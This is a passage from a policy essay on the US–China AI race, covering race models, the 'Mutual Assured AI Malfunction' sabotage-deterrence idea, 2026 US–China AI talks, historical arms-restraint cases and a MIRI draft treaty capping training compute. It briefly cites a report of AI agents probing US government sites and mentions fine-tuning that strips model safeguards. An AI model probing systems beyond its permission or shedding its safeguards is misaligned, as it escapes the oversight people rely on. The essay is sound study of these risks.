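All these models are simpler than the race they describe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has only two identical players, though it notes that the real race may include companies and smaller states. Models of companies leave out the governments above them, and models of states treat "the United States" as a single unified player, in a year when the Pentagon fought Anthropic in two courts. The players in these models also generally agree on how dangerous the technology is, whereas Kratsios and Amodei plainly disagree.

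*Racing to the Precipice* does not consider what the winner does next, which is its most serious omission for the fear of concentrated control. It counts the outcome as a success if the AI works as its makers intended, even if they intended to rule everyone else. The model includes the losers' dislike of this as part of their enmity, but only as a cause of recklessness. It also leaves out people in countries that are not racing.

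### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Unlike the players in these models, real states could also attack each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that they probably would, and that the threat could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

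The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and could endanger everybody if it loses control. Its rivals lose either way, so they have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. If they can credibly threaten to do so, the state may decide not to try.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the attacks might escalate. A state could begin with cyberattacks or by secretly corrupting a rival's model, and in an extreme case could destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The paper suggests that such a standoff may arise by default, and notes that states have often sabotaged each other's military technology. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say they are describing how states would deter each other, not calling for attacks.

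An important difference from nuclear deterrence is that under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes, based on whatever its spies can learn about a training run. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when there is little doubt that one has happened. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. But a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm, which would not show up in satellite photographs.

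Sabotage also might not achieve much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a Californian research group that favours halting frontier AI. Its *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption, which is that states can detect a certain level of progress and stop it, and that this would prevent smarter-than-human AI. If the attacked country still had its researchers, its algorithms and some spare chips, it might be angrier and back at work within months. The forecaster Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

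Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection concerns escalation. States would presumably defend their projects against hackers and saboteurs, and if the defences were good, a missile attack would be the only threat left. An American president would have to threaten to bomb China, or a Chinese leader to bomb the United States, over a computer program that might or might not be close to superintelligence. The rival might not believe the threat, and if it did, both countries would be close to nuclear war.

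In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to Hendrycks's critics. They argue that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning its lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. In their view, the urge to sabotage would exist whether or not anyone had a theory about it, so governments should try to make it less dangerous.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM is reckless, because it is hard to blame a theory for an urge that states would have anyway. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States also held back from attacking the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s, even though the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. The reply is less helpful on what a state can see and how much damage it can do, which are technical and intelligence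 questions that a confident prediction about what superpowers want does not settle.

A threat of force can also be part of a treaty. *Refining MAIM* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His plan also involves bombing, but a country would at least know in advance what the rule was and who had agreed to it.

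### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. They did not discuss chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

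Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later. By the end of it, the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

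The White House added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026) reported the same dialogue and channel, but called the subject "artificial intelligence". The difference is trivial, but it is not a promising start, because the two governments will one day have to agree on what an "incident" is.

Xi said at the summit that AI should always remain under human control. Kratsios was more concerned with limiting what the talks could become. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Talks about AI between two great powers are not global governance in any ordinary sense, though countries outside the talks might have preferred global governance.

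Bessent gave a few more details in a speech in New York on November 10, saying that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

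Trump and Xi then met again in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had stated, more narrowly, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

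The new understanding covers much more and is correspondingly vaguer. For example, even an officer who clicks "approve" on a list of two hundred targets is involved in the decision. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

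Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the September summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. That seems fair. A hotline would help if a runaway AI agent broke into another country's power grid and someone had to explain quickly that it was an accident, but it would not make either side build AI more slowly. At best, regular talks might lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

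A deal that slowed the race would probably require the United States to offer something. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The two states don't need a world authority to enforce the pact as long as both prefer it to a race. But when the prize for coming first is large, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. So far, the United States has offered China a telephone line and has kept chips out of the discussion.

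## Has early restraint ever prevented a weapons race?

Models of AI races suggest that rivals can sometimes do better by holding back, but the models can't show whether real scientists and governments hold back. Four historical episodes give some evidence. Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission quiet in 1939 and 1940. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war. American advisers tried to stop the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. None clearly prevented a race, though giving up biological weapons came closest.

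### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after fleeing Nazi Germany. A neutron, a particle from the core of an atom, would make another atom release two neutrons, which would do the same to other atoms. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and one or two other countries. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, quotes Szilard's prediction that many people would think it too early to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

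Szilard's patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military, according to a study by the researcher Katja Grace, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. Other physicists had good reason to ignore Szilard at the time. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that nobody yet knew of a reaction that would work.

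German chemists discovered the missing reaction, uranium fission, in December 1938. It could sustain a chain reaction only if each split atom released enough neutrons. By mid-March 1939, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University had estimated about two per atom, which was barely enough. Fermi had answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to delay publication because Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, outnumbered him.

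Szilard's friends then proposed an arrangement to other laboratories. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the date of submission protected their claim to a discovery, but the journals would hold the papers back. Copies would circulate privately among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with the plan.

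Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused the request. They had already published the news that fission releases neutrons, and they disliked secrecy on principle. They also needed money for research on nuclear power, which would be harder to get if somebody else published first. The request came from two refugees who, in their view, hardly spoke for American physics, and an American press release had led them to believe, wrongly, that the important facts were already public. They also doubted that papers circulating in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union.

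On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). German scientists quickly wrote to their education ministry and war office, and the result also prompted official research in Britain and perhaps the Soviet Union. Columbia had by then given up on secrecy and released its own papers.

Weart's view that the scheme came "within an inch of success" seems generous. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all independently thought of a chain reaction, within about a week of one another, once they knew about fission. French cooperation might have delayed the official programmes by some months, but German physicists could have done the same experiment.

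Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that suggested a route to plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without seeing its connection with bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, then set up a committee to screen American papers on fission before publication. It promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Within weeks American physicists were censoring themselves almost completely, with no government involvement.

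Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, not from everyone. While he was asking physicists not to publish their research, he was also asking Franklin Roosevelt to support it.

### The withheld graphite result

The best-known claim for Szilard's campaign concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Graphite is a fairly cheap moderator, while heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, is expensive. In the spring of 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite should work. Szilard asked him not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the measurement secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side.

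In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in graphite and concluded that it was unsuitable. Germany relied on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant, and Germany never had enough heavy water. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war.

That now looks unlikely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) checked the wartime measurements against modern data and found that Bothe's graphite really was too impure to use. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 parts per million in the American samples. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The German army knew about it by February 1942 but judged that making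 purer graphite was practically impossible.

The Americans had better raw material. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and American physicists found an unusually clean supply in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its American imports of petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind. According to Park and colleagues, even Fermi's secret figure almost certainly came close to the modern value by accident.

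If Fermi had published, German physicists might have realised sooner that the fault lay in Bothe's sample, but they would still have needed a lot of pure graphite. Soviet physicists did publish an accurate account of graphite in an American journal in 1940, Ord reports, but the Germans don't seem to have noticed it. Grace seems right that the whole campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

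### What the silence gave away

Attentive readers could also infer from the secrecy that there was something to hide. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. He and a colleague reported it in an American journal in 1940 and heard nothing back. While serving in the air force in 1942, Flerov looked through foreign journals and found that leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet project. Ord dates the Soviet realisation earlier, to 1940.

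Flerov's letter was at most one of several influences on the Soviet bomb program. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, had sent Moscow a summary of British bomb research in September 1941. Ord cites estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The Soviets learned the importance of plutonium from spies in 1943, and only then found the Berkeley paper that had upset so many physicists three years earlier.

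The Americans gave away another secret by trying to remove it. The first edition of their official history of the Manhattan Project had a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of waste that can shut a reactor down. They cut the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that the missing sentence must matter.

Hatz describes Ord as more sceptical about secrecy than Grace, and the evidence on the Soviet Union supports Ord. A spy could get past the physicists' self-censorship, and a reader as alert as Flerov could learn from the gaps it left. The censorship may have had its most lasting effect in the United States. Wellerstein told Grace that the screening of papers, which the people who started it expected to be temporary, gradually turned into the Manhattan Project's military secrecy. The scientists therefore helped the US government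 control a weapon they had wanted to keep from another government.

### Germany stops and the Allies carry on

Germany held back from building an atomic bomb in 1942, mainly because it expected the work to take too long. The war in Russia was going badly, and in December 1941 the army decided to drop research that wouldn't produce results in time. It reviewed the uranium work in February 1942 and handed it to a civilian research council. In June the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb might take three or four years. Speer instead funded the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks, roughly two hundred times as much as all of Germany's wartime nuclear research.

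Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they did what they could with the materials they had. But Popp, de Klerk and Reed argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026) that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, even though two refugee physicists in Britain had done so within days. Both sides agree that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb would have required.

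The Allies didn't know about Germany's example, so they didn't follow it. Arthur Compton directed an important part of the American research, and in June 1942, the month of Speer's meeting, he warned that German atomic bombs might fall in 1943. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that the warning also helped Compton argue for faster work.

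Journals in any good physics library held clues about Germany's nuclear work. Germany's best-known nuclear physicists kept publishing throughout the war, often on subjects like cosmic rays that had nothing to do with bombs. Rudolf Peierls, one of the refugees in Britain, read their journals in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. This was Flerov's reasoning in reverse. But an enemy could publish harmless papers as a disguise, a possibility Oppenheimer raised in March 1944 about a German article that seemed surprisingly ignorant.

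British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. General Groves replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any real doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was still telling members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he spoke of the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, who led a team searching captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring.

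By then the Manhattan Project could continue without its original purpose, because it had used so much money and labour that stopping was hardly thinkable, and the bomb could be used against Japan instead. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, and he later said that his reason for being there had disappeared.

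In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl call the Manhattan Project a mistaken sprint, meaning a rush to beat a rival who wasn't competing. They accept that the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little the scientists knew. Their other example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and the United States hurried to build its own. A 1961 intelligence estimate found four operational Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviets had decided against a build-up in 1958.

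Belfield and Ruhl argue that with better intelligence, the United States might have spent the Manhattan Project's money on other weapons and delayed the atomic bomb. The Soviets would also have had fewer secrets to steal. This is plausible, though delay seems much more likely than abandonment. British scientists had convinced the Americans in 1941 that a bomb was practical, and the US government would have wanted one after the war if it hadn't built one during it. Einstein later regretted signing Szilard's letter to Roosevelt, but Wellerstein thinks the letter had little effect on when the bomb appeared, because the main pressure to build it came from Britain.

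Ord thinks racing was reasonable even with hindsight, since Germany had the industry for a bomb project and had started early. Popp and colleagues put the chances lower: Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. The Allies' mistake in 1942 was therefore forgivable. Keeping the project on the same course for the next two years, even as the evidence changed, is harder to defend.

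### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. Teller had wanted one since 1942. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, he and his allies called for an all-out effort to build one.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present at their meeting in late October 1949 opposed it. They thought the existing design might not work and that the effort would take resources from atomic bombs, which were already powerful enough for most military targets. They also objected on moral grounds, because the only obvious use for such a large weapon was to destroy a city and everybody in it.

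The eight disagreed about what to do next. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon, even if the Soviet Union built one, and hoped the example would help limit war. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to make the American promise conditional and invite other countries to make the same one. They pointed out that this needed no inspectors, because any country that wanted a working hydrogen bomb would have to test it, and others could detect the test. American aircraft had just discovered the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust. If a country broke the promise, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

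The US Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Harry Truman had the final say. On 31 January 1950 he asked a committee of three senior officials whether the Russians could build the weapon. They said yes, and Truman approved the work in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes.

The advisers had been right about the design. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam didn't find one that worked until 1951. In November 1952, the United States tested a full-scale device several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1953 that used some fusion but got most of its energy from fission. According to Ord, it tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

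The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, thought the Soviet Union would not have held back if the United States had. He wrote that Stalin and the people around him would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The historian David Holloway also doubts that Stalin would have shown restraint in return. Soviet scientists had begun serious work on fusion weapons by 1948, so they weren't simply reacting to Truman.

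Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, defended the advisers. He argued that even if the United States had waited and the Soviet Union had gone ahead, the Americans would have detected the first Soviet test and could have followed within a few years. In the meantime they would have had a large and growing stock of atomic bombs, and the biggest, tested in 1952, was more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. York concluded that waiting carried little risk and offered a real, if small, chance of avoiding the next stage of the arms race.

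York's argument holds even if Sakharov was right about Stalin, because it doesn't depend on Soviet cooperation. Its weakness is that a test reveals only the end of the work, so a government could have seemed to keep the promise for years while secretly doing everything short of a test, then tested a bomb when it was ready. American leaders would also have had to explain to voters why they had let the Soviets go first, which would have been difficult in 1950.

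A second chance came in 1952, when Vannevar Bush and a panel under Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test to seek an agreement that nobody would test such weapons. Truman's government went ahead with the test on 1 November. Stalin died four months later. Nobody can know whether the new Soviet leaders would have accepted an agreement, but the United States had lost its last chance to propose one before either country had tested a hydrogen bomb.

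### Biological weapons

The United States unilaterally gave up a whole class of weapons in November 1969, when Richard Nixon announced that it would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Britain had given up its biological weapons years earlier.

The weapons Nixon gave up had limited military use. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. A president who wanted to threaten massive retaliation already had nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that because biological weapons are cheap, poorer countries might learn from American research how to get something almost as deadly as a nuclear bomb. The United States had more to gain if no country worked on them.

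The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain drafted the first version. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but in 1971 it supported a separate treaty. Most states have since joined. But the treaty has no inspectors, and a member with a complaint must take it to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

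The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it built a network of laboratories and factories under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

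Some Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty offered no way to show them otherwise. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, so an outsider would have found it hard to tell whether a laboratory was working on weapons, and neither superpower was letting outsiders in.

The Soviet Union raced to build biological weapons for nearly twenty years despite American restraint, but it did so more or less alone. The United States didn't restart its weapons programme, even when it suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk. If Nixon had kept the weapons, the United States would probably have continued a modest programme, the Soviets would have had a better excuse for theirs, and more countries might have copied them. The convention also gave most of the world a rule that governments are ashamed to break openly. That is a real achievement, but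 relying on it would have been dangerous if biological weapons had been the strongest weapons either side had.

### Conditions that made restraint easier

Four conditions come up repeatedly in these cases, though no case had all of them.

| Condition | Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | German bomb, 1942 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Biological weapons, 1969–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A few laboratories, but one refused | A few governments | Two governments | Two main rivals, with many others able to join |
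| Little military value | No | Too slow for the war, in German eyes | Disputed | Yes, for a nuclear power |
| Checkable promises | Publications could be checked, research couldn't | Nobody made one | Tests could be checked, research couldn't | No |
| Good intelligence | No | British intelligence was good by late 1943 | Good on tests, poor on plans | No |

Low military value seems to have mattered most. Germany in 1942 and the United States in 1969 both stopped because they saw little use for the weapon themselves, and neither waited for a rival to agree. Restraint that depended on others joining in failed in Paris in 1939 and was never tried in 1950. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain a decisive weapon, since governments have the most reason to build a weapon they expect to be decisive.

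Restraint is easier with few actors, but less so than one might expect. Szilard needed the agreement of only a few laboratories, and a single refusal ended his plan. The race to build the hydrogen bomb needed only two governments. When there are few participants, each knows that its decision matters, but any one of them can wreck the agreement.

The evidence for checkable promises comes mostly from the failure of a treaty without inspections, the Biological Weapons Convention, which a major member broke. Fermi and Rabi proposed a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb, which a country could not have broken without its first test revealing it, but no government tried the idea. York's argument suggests that a country can also hold back first only if it would still be safe after discovering that its rival had cheated. The United States met this condition both with the hydrogen bomb and when Nixon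 renounced biological weapons, because it had atomic bombs.

Good intelligence doesn't help much unless leaders are willing to act on it. Groves, for example, had a reassuring report more than a year before the atomic bomb was ready. Good intelligence may also be harder to get for software than for missiles. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance in AI fairly easily and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to match it.

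Four cases can't establish a general rule, and three of these aren't really independent. The same physicists keep appearing, and what one side did in 1939 affected what the other could do in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole early history of nuclear control may amount to a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They recommend focusing more on how people made decisions than on the outcome. The Soviet side is harder to study this way because historians have written less about it.

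The selection of cases may also overrepresent failures, because a race that restraint prevented would leave few weapons and little for historians to study. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country is known to have put one there, and it has held so far. But that success, too, involved a weapon the great powers didn't particularly want, since missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit.

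## Could restraint still prevent an AI race?

Supporters of restraint in AI need four things to be true:

1. The race is not yet irreversible.
2. The United States and China would each prefer mutual restraint to racing.
3. Each country could check that the other was complying.
4. The delay would buy something useful.

If all four conditions hold, the two governments have good reason to make an agreement. Earlier attempts to restrain weapons mostly failed because the second or third condition wasn't met, so people who want to restrain AI have had to explain how an AI agreement could do better.

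### From an open letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused in response. In May, Sam Altman and other laboratory heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement did not commit them to any action. Musk announced a new AI company in July.

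The next big appeal, in October 2025, had a narrower target and no fixed end date. Tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. A company could accept this prohibition and keep improving its chatbots. But nobody knows how to tell in advance which improvement will lead to superintelligence, so it was unclear what governments should forbid.

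A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of general-purpose AI until it was safe to continue. The researchers think the halt could last decades. They admitted that the political will for such a treaty did not exist, and suggested that governments start with confidence-building and transparency and work up to it.

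### What the treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues limit training by counting floating-point operations, the elementary sums that chips perform.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, plus written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

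The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone from training an equally capable model by the same methods. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold, but sets it at 10²⁵, and developers who cross it may continue but take on extra duties. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they set the limit low to leave room for error. The coalition's technical staff could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

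The treaty would also restrict chips, measuring computing power against the H100, an Nvidia chip that was standard in AI data centres when the treaty was drafted. Within 120 days, every connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. Running as fast as is realistic, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody with a small private cluster could therefore train a modest model without permission but would find it impractical to train a banned one.

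A third set of rules would require members to ban or closely supervise research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. The research restrictions are the most unusual part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them.

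Each government would first punish its own researchers and companies that broke the rules. If a government itself cheated, the coalition could demand closer monitoring, make it give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. Others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise if its own data centres were bombed.

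### Is it already too late?

Scher and colleagues thought that controlling training would be enough if governments acted soon, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to developing superintelligence just by running. They warned that once models could automate a good deal of AI research, inspectors would also have to police how people used existing models, which would be more intrusive and might not be possible.

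Some of this has now happened. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, and that AI was speeding up parts of the work on the next generation of models. Lehane added that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems drive successive generations of AI with no human help, was not happening. If that account is accurate, the treaty's own reasoning implies that limits on training alone are probably no longer enough.

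That makes the first premise weaker than it was a year ago, but not false. Nobody has built superintelligence. Training frontier models still takes enormous data centres, and only a few companies, mostly in two countries, can do it. An agreement made now would have to be more intrusive than one made in 2025, so if an agreement is worth having at all, there is reason to hurry.

Open-weight models raise a different version of the objection, because nobody can recall them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many are free to download. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from making those models much more capable.

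The treaty would not stop the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, which takes far less than 10²³ operations. Someone worried about superintelligence can accept that, since no published model is close to it, but the treaty would do much less for someone worried about criminals using AI to hack hospitals, because the models that already help with such attacks would remain available. The longer an agreement takes, the more capable the freely available models will be when it begins.

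### Does a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

People who want America to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they are reasons not to race. The paper argues that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, because a rival that expects to lose permanently has a reason to attack while it still can. It would also make developers more likely to lose control of the AI, because they would be in a hurry. If the winner does keep control, liberal democracy would still be at risk, because somebody in the winner's government or leading company would hold a power that courts and elections may be too weak to check.

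*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma many people assume. The two dilemmas differ in which outcome a state most wants. The table gives invented scores for one state, with higher scores being better.

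| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so trust doesn't help. In the trust dilemma, a state does best by holding back if it is sure its rival will too. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back scores 3*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. With these scores, verification only has to convince each government that the other is more likely to comply than to cheat, though they would need more confidence than that if being left behind were worse than the table assumes.

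The argument works well against somebody who wants a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it starts from that person's own beliefs, but it doesn't work against a leader who rejects them. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), Donald Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. After the September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead. A president who expects to win safely is in the prisoner's dilemma column.

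So the second premise is false of the American government at present, if its president means what he says. It is harder to judge for China. Xi has said that AI should stay under human control, but that is not an offer to stop developing it. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. Perhaps it should, but many of the experts who give such estimates are still building the technology, so knowing about the risk doesn't reliably make people stop.

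### Would a pause hand the lead to somebody less careful?

If only one country paused, its rivals would probably catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company drew level. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The researchers accept this objection to a partial pause, which is why they want a worldwide treaty backed by force.

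American advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb could argue that the country's atomic bombs would keep it safe if the Soviet Union cheated. A lead of a few months in AI offers much less protection. The draft treaty would give up even that lead, as its writers admit. This makes it harder to win support for in Washington than the Baruch Plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process.

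### How inspectors would check

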